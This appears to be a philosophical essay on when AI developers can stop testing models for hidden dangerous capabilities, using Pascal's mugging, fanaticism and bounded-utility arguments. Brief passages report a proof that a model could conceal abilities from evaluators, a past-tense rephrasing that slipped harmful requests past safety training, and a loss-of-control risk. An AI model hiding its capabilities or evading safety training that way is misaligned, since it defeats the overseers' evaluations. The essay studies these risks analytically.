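# Pascal's mugging and the fear that untested prompts hide dangerous AI capabilities

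## Why capability tests cannot prove absence, and what Pascal's mugging is

Developers of large AI models, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone make a biological weapon. A test can show that a model has such a capability but not that it lacks one, because testers try only some of the possible prompts, and one they missed might work. If the possible harm is large enough, even a tiny chance of this seems to justify another round of testing, then another, so that the model is never released. Philosophers call this kind of argument Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger persuades a careful reasoner to hand over money by promising or threatening something enormous and very improbable. Most people feel that paying the stranger is a mistake, but it has proved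 hard to say which step of the reasoning is wrong. A developer who wants to stop testing needs an answer too, preferably one based on more than dislike of the conclusion.

### What a failed test leaves open

A prompt is the text a person gives a model to get it to do a task. A scaffold is software around the model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or other copies of itself. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance on a task, by prompting, scaffolding or further training. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists some of the usual techniques. Testers write prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, give it access to a command line or the internet, generate many answers and keep the best, or have several copies of the model criticise each other's work. The institute compares the gains to those from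 using five to twenty times as much computing power in training.

A latent capability is something a model could do under some prompt or scaffold but that nobody has yet seen it do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives a good example. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out unaided. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official scaffold, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. OpenAI then turned on one setting that keeps the reasoning and another that summarises old material instead of deleting it, and the same model scored 38.3%. OpenAI put the average human tester at 48%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but the explanation is easy to believe, since anyone who forgot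 every plan after each move would play badly.

Sometimes a model fails a task only because the testers didn't let it use enough tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* describes a simulated network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model finished it until the testers allowed at least 30 million tokens. Allowing more tokens doesn't always help. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual token limit. So a failure may mean that the model can't do the task or that the testers stopped too early, and the score alone doesn't show which.

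One success is enough to show that a model can do something, barring luck and leaked answers, because the claim requires only one prompt and scaffold that work. Showing that the model cannot do it would mean ruling out every prompt and scaffold, and there are far too many possible prompts to try them all. Failed attempts therefore don't prove that the capability is absent. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes this as a distinction between competence, which is having a capability, and performance, which is showing it. Mahran (2026) calls the point "a commonplace" in *What Lies Beyond Perception*.

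The list of things to try also keeps growing after the tests are over. Goemans (2026) describes "non-model gains", improvements that come from more computing power at the time of use or from better surrounding systems, with no advance in the model itself. A model could pass every test in January and fail one in June because somebody wrote a better scaffold in May. Small changes of wording can matter as well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which merely putting a harmful request into the past tense got it past a model's safety training. (That is a failure of the model's refusals, which is a slightly different thing from a hidden ability, but a tester could miss either in the same way.)

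Mahran has a different worry, that a model might hide what it can do. Mahran proves that a model that can draw every distinction its evaluator draws, and others too, can answer as if it could draw no more than the evaluator, and that harder elicitation will not expose it. Untested prompts are a problem even when a model hides nothing. In that case, harder elicitation does help, and evaluators have to decide when to stop.

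### When another round is worth its cost

Decision theory's standard tools for this include expected loss and the value of information. The expected loss of a choice is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability, so a 1% chance of losing $1 million is an expected loss of $10,000. The value of information is how much a further test is expected to improve a decision, which can be weighed against the resources the test requires. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as the amount by which a signal could reduce expected loss if the person receiving it used it optimally.

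So a test is worth nothing if no result would change what the developer does. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) gives a short proof and credits the general idea to Howard (1966). For a fixed action, the expected loss averaged over all possible test results equals the expected loss before the test. A developer who will release the model whatever the result, or who has already decided never to release it, therefore gains nothing by testing it.

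Take a developer in between, who will release the model unless a test turns up the dangerous capability. Call the loss from releasing a dangerous model L and the cost of one more round of testing c. Let p be the chance that this round finds the capability and so averts the loss. The round is then worth p × L on average, and the developer should test again while

p × L > c.

The break-even probability is c / L, the value of p at which the round is just worth its cost. The probability p is smaller than the chance that the model is dangerous. If that chance is 1 in 10, and a round of testing would catch the problem 1 time in 100, then p is at most 1 in 1,000.

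Suppose that a round of testing costs $1 million, which is high compared with the cost of running standard benchmarks. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that running nine models through nine benchmarks once costs about $40,000, and estimates that doing it eight times to get reliable figures would cost $320,000. Tests for dangerous capabilities can cost more. One evaluator said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that a realistic hacking test would require buying details of unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. The speaker in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* guesses that thorough testing of new capabilities would cost millions of dollars a year.

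| Loss that the round could avert | L | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| A very costly disaster | $10 billion | 1 in 10,000 |
| The death of all 8 billion people, at an assumed $10 million per life | $80 million billion (8 × 10^16) | about 1.25 × 10^-11, or 1 in 80 billion |
| A loss with no upper limit | unbounded | zero |

The first row's threshold, 1 in 10,000, is an ordinary level of risk. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people routinely insure against, or take steps to prevent, risks of one in a million, which are a hundred times less likely. The threshold in the second row is 80,000 times smaller than one in a million, and it is hard to imagine what could justify claiming that p is below it. In the third row any p above zero is enough, so testing never ends, which in practice means the developer never releases the model.

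Counting the cost of delay as well doesn't change this much. Testers told Axios that they sometimes get days with a model instead of the weeks they used to get, which suggests that developers find delay expensive. If each round also delayed a release, at a cost of $99 million, c would be $100 million. The thresholds in the first two rows would rise a hundredfold, to 1 in 100 and 1 in 800 million, and the threshold in the third would still be zero.

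The rule can also err in the opposite direction, toward too little testing, because it considers only the next round. *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (2026) notes that, under a similar rule, several tests can be useful together even if none is worth running alone. If a new scaffold took three rounds of work to build, a developer who asked before each round whether that round alone would justify the effort might never start.

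Testers do use a different kind of stopping rule. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes one from the AI Security Institute that ends a test once the estimate of the model's success rate is precise enough, for example when a 97% credible interval (the range that holds the true rate with 97% probability) is less than five percentage points wide. The rule includes extra precautions for measured rates under 1%, where a rare success matters most. In trials, it would have saved between 57% and 97% of the planned attempts. However, the rule does not use L, and it measures precision only on a fixed list of questions, so even a very precise success rate on those questions does not show what would happen with another prompt.

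### The two muggings

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, introduced the thought experiment in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The carets are a notation for very large numbers. 3^3 is 27, and 3^^3 is 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of threes about 7.6 trillion layers high, each the exponent of the one below, and 3^^^^3 is vastly larger still. The stranger is almost certainly lying. But on the usual formal versions of Occam's razor, the probability of a hypothesis depends on the length of its description, and 3^^^^3 takes only a few symbols to write. Adding a few more symbols makes the threat only slightly less probable but vastly bigger, so when probability is multiplied by the number of deaths, the threat outweighs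 everything else in the calculation.

Yudkowsky would not pay, but admitted to having no satisfactory explanation for refusing. One option was to treat hypotheses that need a huge amount of computation as less probable. Yudkowsky commented, "This is a hack that solves the problem, but is it true?" The same comment applies to most of the proposals made since.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the case into a dialogue, *Pascal's mugging* (2009). The mugger has forgotten to bring a gun, so he offers to pay Pascal a much larger sum tomorrow in exchange for his wallet now. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger keeps such a promise at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the wallet's contents. Pascal sensibly replies that the larger the promised sum, the less likely the mugger is to pay it.

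The mugger then claims magical powers, and asks how likely it is that he has them and will keep *any* promise he makes that night, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. After hearing this, the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in exchange for the wallet, which holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to Pascal. The expected gain is 100 days against a loss of one, so Pascal hands the wallet over. I think he lost it less because of the arithmetic than because he agreed to a single probability before hearing the size of the promise.

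Both cases borrow from Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that belief in God is the better bet however improbable God is, because the reward is infinite. Critics of the wager can object that infinities behave oddly. Yudkowsky, for example, argues that there are many possible gods with conflicting demands, and that the infinite rewards cancel out because they are all the same size. Finite stakes don't cancel as easily, because the slightest difference in probability, multiplied by 3^^^^3, decides the matter. When Bostrom's Pascal wonders whether he is confused about infinity, the mugger assures him that his own powers are "strictly finite".

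A Pascal's mugging doesn't need to involve magic, either. In Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), a mugger in a pub wants a pint and relies only on plausible facts about the long-term future and a tiny but realistic chance that an everyday action affects it.

### The untried prompt in the mugger's place

With an AI model, the untried prompt takes the place of the mugger. The payment is the $1 million for another round of testing, or the benefits lost if the model is never released. The threat is the catastrophe that would follow if the prompt worked and the developer had not found it first. The developer cannot prove that the prompt would fail, just as Pascal cannot prove that the mugger lacks magic powers. A developer can also repeat Pascal's concession by settling on some small probability that an untried prompt unlocks "something terrible" before asking how terrible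 it might be.

The comparison with Pascal's mugging can hold even if the overall risk from AI is 10%, because p in the stopping rule is the chance that one more round makes the difference, which can still be minute. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the principle that the bigger a possible disaster, the lower the probability at which people should take it seriously. To the objection that this would prohibit almost anything, it replies that the probabilities claimed for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. That may be right about AI as a whole, but it doesn't show that p is large.

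The comparison is also imperfect because the fear of untested prompts doesn't require anyone to make a threat. Readers who commented on Yudkowsky's post objected that the mugger has an obvious motive to lie, and that anyone who pays will soon meet more muggers. Neither objection applies to an untried prompt, because there is no mugger to disbelieve or deter. But there is also no testimony that the prompt would reveal a dangerous capability.

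Pascal also loses his wallet only once, whereas a developer who pays for a round and finds nothing still has untried prompts, and the same argument applies to them. If p stayed at 1 in 10,000, the developer would pay for 10,000 rounds on average before finding anything, which would cost $10 billion. But repetition can also be a reason to pay. According to a comment under *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, a choice looks less like a mugging when many small actions can add up to a significant change, and a long programme of testing might be such a case.

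The most important difference is probably that the developer can gather evidence. Pascal has to decide in the alley, and he would learn nothing about the Seventh Dimension, where the mugger claims to come from, by handing over his wallet. If skilled testers try hard to find a dangerous capability and fail, p should drop by an amount that depends on how well their attempts represent the ones they didn't make. Enough failed attempts can in principle bring p below c / L if L has a limit, but not if L is unlimited, because no number of failures brings p to zero.

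## The case for taking every untested possibility at face value

The most direct response to the mugging is to accept it. An untried prompt then counts at its full expected loss, however improbable the catastrophe, and a developer who can't show that p is below c / L must keep testing or withhold the model. Few people like this conclusion, but the case for it is fairly strong, partly because a test that finds no dangerous capability can show so little, and partly because every way of rejecting the conclusion has drawbacks.

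### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a model's success on a test sets a lower bound on its abilities, but a decision to release the model depends on an upper bound. If a model becomes dangerous at skill level T, and the best performance anyone has elicited is s, the tests show only that its true skill is at least s, but the developer needs to know that it is below T.

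The main example for this view is from 2024. GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of memory error) in one security benchmark. With a new scaffold, Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when given several attempts. The 5% score had understated the model's ability by a factor of at least 14.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) turns the argument into a demand on developers. Anyone who infers that a model is safe because it failed tests of dangerous capabilities is assuming that the testers thought of every relevant way to cause harm, and that a model which fails the test tasks would fail the real ones too. They are also assuming that the testers got close enough to the model's best performance, which is called adequate elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish these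 assumptions and justify them to outside experts, and they want development to stop if the justification is inadequate.

How close testers must get to the limit of what a model can do depends on the threat. Against human misuse, they only have to get more out of the model than an attacker could, and they may manage this if they can retrain it or use a version without safety training. If the threat is a model acting on its own, they have to get near the limit, and Barnett and Thiergart say it is currently unclear how anyone could justify claiming they had.

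The logical point is sound, but they also claim that a failed test is not, by itself, strong evidence of absence. That surely depends on who ran the test and how hard the testers tried. They don't demand certainty for high-risk systems, only that the assumptions hold with "very high probability", and they give no figure. An expected-loss calculation would supply one, since the chance that elicitation was inadequate, multiplied by the chance that another round would reveal it, has to fall below c / L. If L has no limit, the developer needs certainty. Some developers add safeguards when they can't rule a capability out, but a safeguard also has some small chance of failing. So the lower-bound argument leads to endless testing only if a tiny chance of a vast loss should count in full, which is a claim about how to make decisions rather than about AI.

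### The devil's tickets

The best-known argument that a tiny chance of an enormous outcome should count in full comes from the philosophers Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999. The next offer is 100 years with probability 0.999², or about 0.998. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and cuts the chance of getting it by only 0.1%, so each seems worth taking. But after 50,000 trades, the person has given up a certain year of life for a ticket that promises 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and will almost certainly die that night.

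The chain also works with losses, and this version is the one that matters for testing. It starts with a certain loss of $1 million, the assumed price of one more round. A 99.9% chance of losing $10 million is worse than that, and a 99.8% chance of losing $100 million is worse still. After 50,000 steps, a minute chance of an immense loss is worse than the certain loss of $1 million, so the developer should pay for the round. The argument assumes only that a loss ten times as large and very slightly less likely is worse, and that "worse than" is transitive, so if A is worse than B, and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. It doesn't require multiplying probabilities by losses.

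Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value gambles has at least one of three awkward properties.

| Property | What one has to accept | What it means for ending tests |
|---|---|---|
| Recklessness | However good a sure thing is, and however tiny a probability above zero, some finite prize is large enough to make the gamble better | If possible losses have no limit, no probability above zero is small enough to justify stopping |
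| Timidity | In some cases no increase in the prize, however vast, makes up for a slight fall in its probability | The developer can stop, but must somewhere treat a catastrophe a trillion times worse, and barely less likely, as no more worth preventing |
| Non-transitivity | A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C | The developer can stop, but must agree at every step that the next threat is worse and still rank the last one below the price of a test |

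The argument still works with smaller steps. If a fall of 0.1% seems too much, the devil can offer 0.0001% and make more trades. A finite number of slight reductions will take a probability from 1 down to any level above zero. Unless one of the trades is a bad one, transitivity implies that the final gamble is at least as good as the starting point.

Beckstead and Thomas argue that refusing even one trade out of 50,000 means giving up more than it seems to, because a timid person's choices depend on things that are irrelevant to those choices. Francis, in *Summary*, retells their example in terms of lives saved. The columns show three possible states of the world and their probabilities.

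| | Probability p | Probability q | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | n saved | n saved | 0 saved |
| Option B | n + N saved | 0 saved | 0 saved |

Let N be a trillion times n, and q less than a trillionth of p. Option A has a very slightly higher chance of saving someone, but option B would save vastly more people. In some such case, a timid person won't rank B above A. Now suppose that the n people in the first column live in a distant galaxy, where somebody else may or may not rescue them, whatever happens here. The choice doesn't affect them, so we can leave them out of the table. B is then obviously better, because it offers a far larger chance p of saving N people, while A offers only a tiny chance q of saving n. So the timid person's answer depends on a rescue attempt in another galaxy. A developer who was timid about losses might likewise need to know about distant civilisations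 before deciding whether to run another test.

Giving up transitivity avoids this, but Francis asks how the last deal could fail to be better than the first if the deals keep getting better. A developer would stop if they compared the final catastrophe directly with the cost of a test, but carry on if they reached it through the chain. Beckstead and Thomas mostly set this option aside, though they concede that their results make it somewhat more credible.

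### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Other philosophers use the name fanaticism for what Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness, and a few of them think it is correct. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) begins with a donor who has $2,000, which could either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund speculative physics with a minute chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the far future. Wilkinson's own intuition is to prevent the death, at least if the chance is something like 1 in 10^100.

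Wilkinson doesn't trust that intuition, because people are bad at judging small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, subjects wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. If people treat a 1% chance as zero, their feeling that an untried prompt is too unlikely to matter is weak evidence. The feeling could still be right at 1 in 10^21, but it needs other support.

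Wilkinson grants that the chain of gambles may not convince everyone, since a reader could find it easier to refuse one of the trades than to accept fanaticism. A further argument uses scale independence, the principle that if one gamble is at least as good as another, it stays so when every value in both is multiplied by the same positive number. Suppose a developer would never give up $1 million to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of catastrophe, however large the catastrophe. (The dollars stand for units of moral value, which are always worth the same, whereas a real dollar can matter more to a poor person than to a rich one.) Scale independence implies that the developer should also refuse to give up even one dollar to remove that chance, however large the catastrophe.

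If so, then multiplying both the dollar and the catastrophe by a million reverses the decision, although the two choices have the same structure. If no sum is small enough, then somewhere between one in a trillion and certainty there must be two probabilities, as close together as anyone likes, such that preventing an astronomical loss at the lower one is never better than preventing a trivial loss at the higher one. Wilkinson finds both results more absurd than fanaticism. The second does look very bad. The first is easier to accept, because someone who thinks that losses have a maximum will expect a choice near the maximum to differ from the same choice at a smaller scale.

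### When the sums don't settle

Taking every possibility at face value has a problem of its own, which shows up in an old puzzle, the St Petersburg gamble. A coin is tossed until it lands heads. The player gets 2 units of value if that happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. The expected value is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which is infinite, although every possible prize is finite. The gamble is therefore better than anything it can pay. With losses in place of prizes, a developer would give up more to avoid the gamble than it could ever cost.

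Dropping expected value doesn't remove the puzzle. Beckstead and Thomas show that anyone reckless can build a similar gamble. It starts with any prize, then adds a second so large that a 50% chance of it is better than getting the first for sure, then a third so large that a 25% chance of it is better than getting the second for sure, and so on. A gamble that combines all these chances is better than each of its own outcomes.

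The difficulty gets worse for a developer when vast gains are possible as well as vast losses. Suppose that releasing a model brings a ½ chance of losing 2 units, a ¼ chance of gaining 4, a ⅛ chance of losing 8, and so on. The terms of the expected value are −1, +1, −1, +1, and the running total alternates between −1 and 0 forever. Adding up all the losses first gives minus infinity, and adding up all the gains first gives plus infinity. If withholding the model has no definite expected value either, the two options can't be compared this way. The argument for testing forever assumed that only releasing the model risked an unlimited loss. If both options have unlimited stakes, taking every possibility at face value may give no reason to prefer either testing or releasing.

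Comparing two options case by case, instead of comparing their totals, partly solves the problem. It shows that the "Petrograd" gamble is better than St Petersburg because it always pays one unit more, even though both have infinite expected value. It helps less with choosing between releasing and withholding, because the differences between them can grow without limit in both directions.

The possibility of an infinite payoff makes the problem worse, since a reckless person will prefer any chance of one to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have to divide their resources between building a utopia and researching ways to attain infinite value, which they are nearly sure is unattainable. If they are reckless, they will probably spend almost everything on the research. They will grow more and more certain that it is futile but never stop, because they will never be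 completely certain. A developer who tests forever for dangerous capabilities is in much the same position.

St Petersburg gambles also weaken the arguments for fanaticism. The galaxy example seemed to rest on a principle called separability, that distant events unaffected by a choice can't change which option is better. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) shows that this can't be true in general if all that matters is the number of happy lives. Let W be a St Petersburg lottery that creates 2, 4, 8 or more happy lives, and toss one extra coin. Lottery X creates one life if the extra coin lands heads, and otherwise twice W's number minus one. Lottery Y does the same with heads and tails swapped. X and Y each create 1, 3, 7 and so on with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, so W is better than either. By separability, W here and a copy with the same result in a distant galaxy should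 be better than X here and Y there. But however the coins land, both pairs create twice W's number of lives, so neither pair can be better.

Russell finds that a narrower principle, covering only gambles with finitely many outcomes, avoids the contradiction and supports fanaticism. But the reasons for believing the narrow principle seem to support the general one equally well. Russell ends undecided about fanaticism, which seems right. The galaxy example still makes timidity look strange, but it is now much less clear that recklessness is any less strange.

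### Opposite catastrophes

Even without infinite sums, a developer can imagine catastrophes that testing would cause. Testing might hold back a model that would have designed a vaccine to stop a pandemic. A test might also set off the harm, and Barnett and Thiergart warn that merely training a powerful misaligned model and using it internally could lead to a loss of control. If the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to justify another round of testing, it is also enough to rule that round out.

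The philosopher Neil Manson made this objection to strong forms of the precautionary principle in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002). Manson divides such principles into a kind of damage, a standard of evidence and a remedy. In what Manson calls the catastrophe principle, the damage is catastrophic, the standard is mere possibility, and the remedy is to stop the activity. But stopping could possibly lead to a catastrophe too, so the principle also forbids its own remedy. Pascal's wager faces the same problem, because a rival god might punish the belief it recommends. Weaker precautionary principles avoid the objection because they require some evidence of danger.

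In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) proves impossibility results for two plausible formulations of the principle. The results show how hard it is to combine the principle with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. Developers make such a trade-off whenever they release anything, so they may have trouble following the principle.

Opposite catastrophes cancel out only if their probabilities match exactly, as Yudkowsky points out for finite stakes in *Pascal's Mugging*. Suppose one more round has a 1 in a billion chance of averting human extinction, and the delay has a 0.9 in a billion chance of causing it. If extinction is valued at $80 million billion, as before, the difference of 1 in 10 billion is worth $8 million, eight times the price of the round. If the two probabilities were swapped, the delay would do $8 million of expected harm.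 Nobody can estimate such chances to within a tenth of a billionth, so although the calculation has a definite answer, the developer has no way of finding it.

A reader who commented on *Pascal's Mugging* observed that typing "QWERTYUIOP" might conceivably cause disaster on another world, but people type it anyway because they have no reason to think it more likely to do harm than good. Another replied that the mugger's threat is different because people keep their word more often than chance would dictate. An untested prompt falls somewhere between these cases. Nobody has made a threat, but tests with better scaffolds have repeatedly found abilities that earlier tests missed, which is a reason to expect further tests to find more. There is also evidence that capable models do good, and therefore that delaying them does harm. A developer can weigh the evidence on both sides in the ordinary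 way, but the decision then rests on that evidence rather than on the mere possibility that an untested prompt is dangerous.

### Putting a cap on the loss

Someone who wants to keep expected loss, and also wants it to give answers, can set a maximum. The cap might be a factual claim, for instance that no model could do worse than kill everyone alive. Or it might be a claim about value or preference, on which losses beyond a certain size add less and less. One formula for the second kind counts a loss of size x as

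M × x / (x + M)

where M is the cap. A loss much smaller than M counts almost in full, a loss equal to M counts as half of M, and no loss ever counts as more than M.

With either kind of cap, the probabilities add up to 1 and no single loss exceeds M, so the expected loss can't exceed M. If gains are also capped, every option has a definite expected value. The devil's chain also has to end. Starting from $1 million, with a cap at the value of everyone alive, only ten tenfold increases are possible, and by then the probability has fallen only to about 99%. Smaller increases, each just enough to offset the fall in probability, can lower it to 1 in 80 billion but no further. The cap makes the developer timid, in Beckstead and Thomas's sense, but it also makes the stopping rule well defined.

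It doesn't make the break-even probability large. The table keeps the earlier assumptions of $1 million per round and $10 million per life. Its last row uses Bostrom's estimate, quoted by Russell, that the Virgo Supercluster could hold 10^23 people.

| Largest loss that counts | Value | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 deaths | $10 billion | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 deaths | $1 trillion | 1 in a million |
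| Everyone now alive | $8 × 10^16 | 1 in 80 billion |
| 10^23 future lives | $10^30 | 1 in 10^24 |

A developer could stop at 1 in 10,000 because of the cap alone only by treating the death of everyone on Earth as no worse than 1,000 deaths. Under any defensible cap, the developer would still need evidence that p is below one in many billions. Counting future people also changes the threshold by a factor of more than ten trillion, and no test of a model will settle whether to count them.

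The best reason for a cap comes from a theorem unrelated to mugging. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility, where utility is a number that represents how much the person prefers each outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* mentions that the theorem needs an additional axiom when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. Roughly, the axiom requires that if one gamble is at least as good as every possible outcome of a second gamble, it is also at least as good as the second gamble itself.

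Unlimited utility conflicts with this axiom. The St Petersburg gamble is better than every prize in the Petrograd gamble, so by the axiom it must be at least as good as Petrograd. But Petrograd's prize is always one unit larger, so Petrograd must be better. Anyone who accepts Savage's axioms must therefore accept a limit on utility, regardless of Pascal's mugging.

The axioms are open to doubt. Someone convinced that each additional death is as bad as the last could take the result as evidence against them. *Unbounded utility functions and precommitment* suggests that the axioms may be stronger than necessary, since people needn't consider every conceivable gamble, but finds no satisfying principle for ruling out gambles of the St Petersburg kind. Savage's theorem shows that a developer's utilities must have some limit, but not whether that limit is at 1,000 deaths, 10^23, or some other number.

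Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of a cap on how bad things can get, because another year of suffering doesn't seem to matter less when there has already been a lot of it. A cap can also produce bizarre choices that few people could accept if real deaths were at stake. Suppose two policies both depend on a coin toss. If it lands heads, the first policy leads to a catastrophe already close to the cap, and the second to one a trillion times larger. If it lands tails, the second policy spares one person a slight headache. The second policy comes out better, because the two catastrophes are so close to the cap that they count as practically equal, and avoiding the headache is enough to outweigh the difference.

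Doubt about the cap may be enough to remove it. On a popular view, a person who is unsure which theory of value is correct should treat that uncertainty like any other and maximise expected utility across the theories. Beckstead and Thomas show that the person's overall utility is then a weighted sum of the utilities each theory assigns. If even one theory with a positive weight has no cap, the sum has none. A developer who is 99% confident that losses have a maximum would still have a break-even probability of zero. The developer could avoid this by acting only on the theory they find most credible, but they would then be ignoring a 1% chance of being wrong about what matters, which may be hard to justify if they worry about untried prompts.

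## Lowering the probability as the claimed stakes rise

Someone who thinks each further death matters as much as the last can leave losses uncapped and argue instead, as Bostrom's Pascal does at first, that larger catastrophes are less probable. This works only if the probability p falls at least as fast as the loss L rises. If multiplying L by ten divides p by ten, then p × L stays the same, and a bigger threat is no more persuasive than a smaller one. If it only halves p, then p × L grows fivefold each time, and the mugger can succeed by threatening a large enough loss.

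A developer can't just declare that p falls fast enough, because p is supposed to be a belief about the world, and wanting to stop testing isn't evidence about a model. The two best-known proposals give reasons for p to fall. One is based on how few people can control the fates of many others, and the other on how unreliable estimates of enormous effects tend to be.

### Few people can hold the fates of many

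The economist Robin Hanson made the argument about control in a comment under *Pascal's Mugging*. Other readers wanted to assign a low probability to worlds where a great many people get hurt. Hanson thought it more promising to assume that what happens in such worlds has little correlation with what any random person claims they can cause. There may well be 3^^^^3 people somewhere, but hardly any of them can control what happens to all the others.

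In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. The prior, which is the probability of a hypothesis before one considers the evidence at hand, goes down in proportion to the number of people one would be in a position to affect. The penalty follows from counting. Suppose that each person's fate depends on at most k other people. A population of T people then contains at most k × T links between a person and someone who controls that person's fate. Anyone who controls the fates of N people uses up N of these links, so at most k × T / N people can be in that position. The chance that a randomly chosen person is one of them is therefore at most

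k / N.

On a planet of 8 billion where each person's fate depends on one other person, for example, at most 8,000 people can each control a million fates. Yudkowsky instead allows ten decisive occasions in each life, with ten people sharing responsibility for each, which makes k equal to 100. The total population T cancels out, so the mugger can't avoid the limit by describing a bigger universe.

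If the chance of controlling N lives is k / N, the expected number of lives at stake is k / N × N, which is just k. So N cancels too, and a threat to 3^^^^3 people deserves no more attention than a threat to a thousand unless there is better evidence for it. The strength of evidence is its likelihood ratio R, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. With k set to 1, Bayes' theorem raises the probability from 1 / N to about R / (R + N), so the expected number of lives is about

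N × R / (N + R).

This is the same formula as for a capped loss, with R in place of the cap. The table assumes evidence with a likelihood ratio of a million.

| Lives claimed (N) | Probability after the evidence | Expected lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 999 |
| 1 million | 50% | 500,000 |
| 8 billion | about 1 in 8,000 | just under 1 million |
| 10^100 | 1 in 10^94 | 1 million |

Evidence this strong makes a claim about 1,000 lives believable, but no claim, however large, counts for more than a million lives. This cap depends on the strength of the evidence, so nobody has to choose it, and every death still counts in full.

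The penalty doesn't solve the problem raised by Beckstead and Thomas's devil. They stipulate the chance that each ticket works and ask which ticket is better. Hanson's argument is a reason to doubt that anyone will ever hold such a ticket, but it doesn't settle how to rank the tickets.

The leverage penalty also has two problems. If the prior probability of saving N lives is exactly 1 / N and there is no evidence either way, paying the mugger five dollars saves one life on average, so paying is still worthwhile. A character in *Pascal's Muggle* haggles the mugger down to a penny for a five-hundredth as many lives, and under the penalty the penny also saves one life on average. The second problem is that N can take infinitely many values. If each one contributes one expected life, the total is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite, as in the St Petersburg gamble. Yudkowsky therefore combines the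 leverage penalty with a complexity penalty, which lowers the probability of hypotheses that take longer to describe.

### The Muggle

Yudkowsky's main worry is that the penalty might be too strong for even striking evidence to overcome. His essay is named after a story in which a mugger asks a Muggle (the Harry Potter term for a person without magic) for five dollars, offering to save a googolplex of lives in return. A googolplex is 10^(10^100). The Muggle refuses, because the chance of being able to help so many people is only about one in a googolplex. The mugger then tears a hole in the sky, and people in the next street start screaming. The Muggle now accepts that the mugger may be running the world as a simulation, but still doesn't believe the claim about the googolplex of lives and refuses to pay.

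Given the prior, the Muggle's arithmetic is correct. Evidence can be measured in bits, each of which doubles the odds. Twenty bits multiply the odds by about a million, and writing down the results of 20 coin tosses provides that much evidence for one particular sequence. Overcoming a prior of one in a googolplex takes more than a googol bits. Yudkowsky sets a very generous upper limit of 10^(10^26) to 1 on the likelihood ratio of everything a person could see and hear in a century. Long before the evidence got that strong, it would be more likely that the person's neurons had rearranged by chance and caused a hallucination.

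A few days later, a colleague at the physics institute where the Muggle works presents simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. The Muggle notices that our descendants could use dark energy for computing and create about a googolplex of people if the equations are right. People alive today could then affect a googolplex of others by surviving or failing to survive, so the Muggle concludes that the equations must be wrong. This is more worrying than the scene in the alley, because nobody is asking for money and the evidence is good. A developer with a similar prior could watch a working demonstration of a dangerous capability and dismiss it because it threatened so many people.

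The penalty lowers the probability much less when the stakes fit inside the visible universe. Yudkowsky supposes, very loosely, that the galaxies humanity could reach might support 10^80 centuries of life, and that the fate of those galaxies depends on the 10^11 or so people who have ever lived on Earth. If all those people share the responsibility, and there are up to ten decisive occasions, k is 10^12. The prior probability of being in such a position is then 10^12 / 10^80, or 10^-68.

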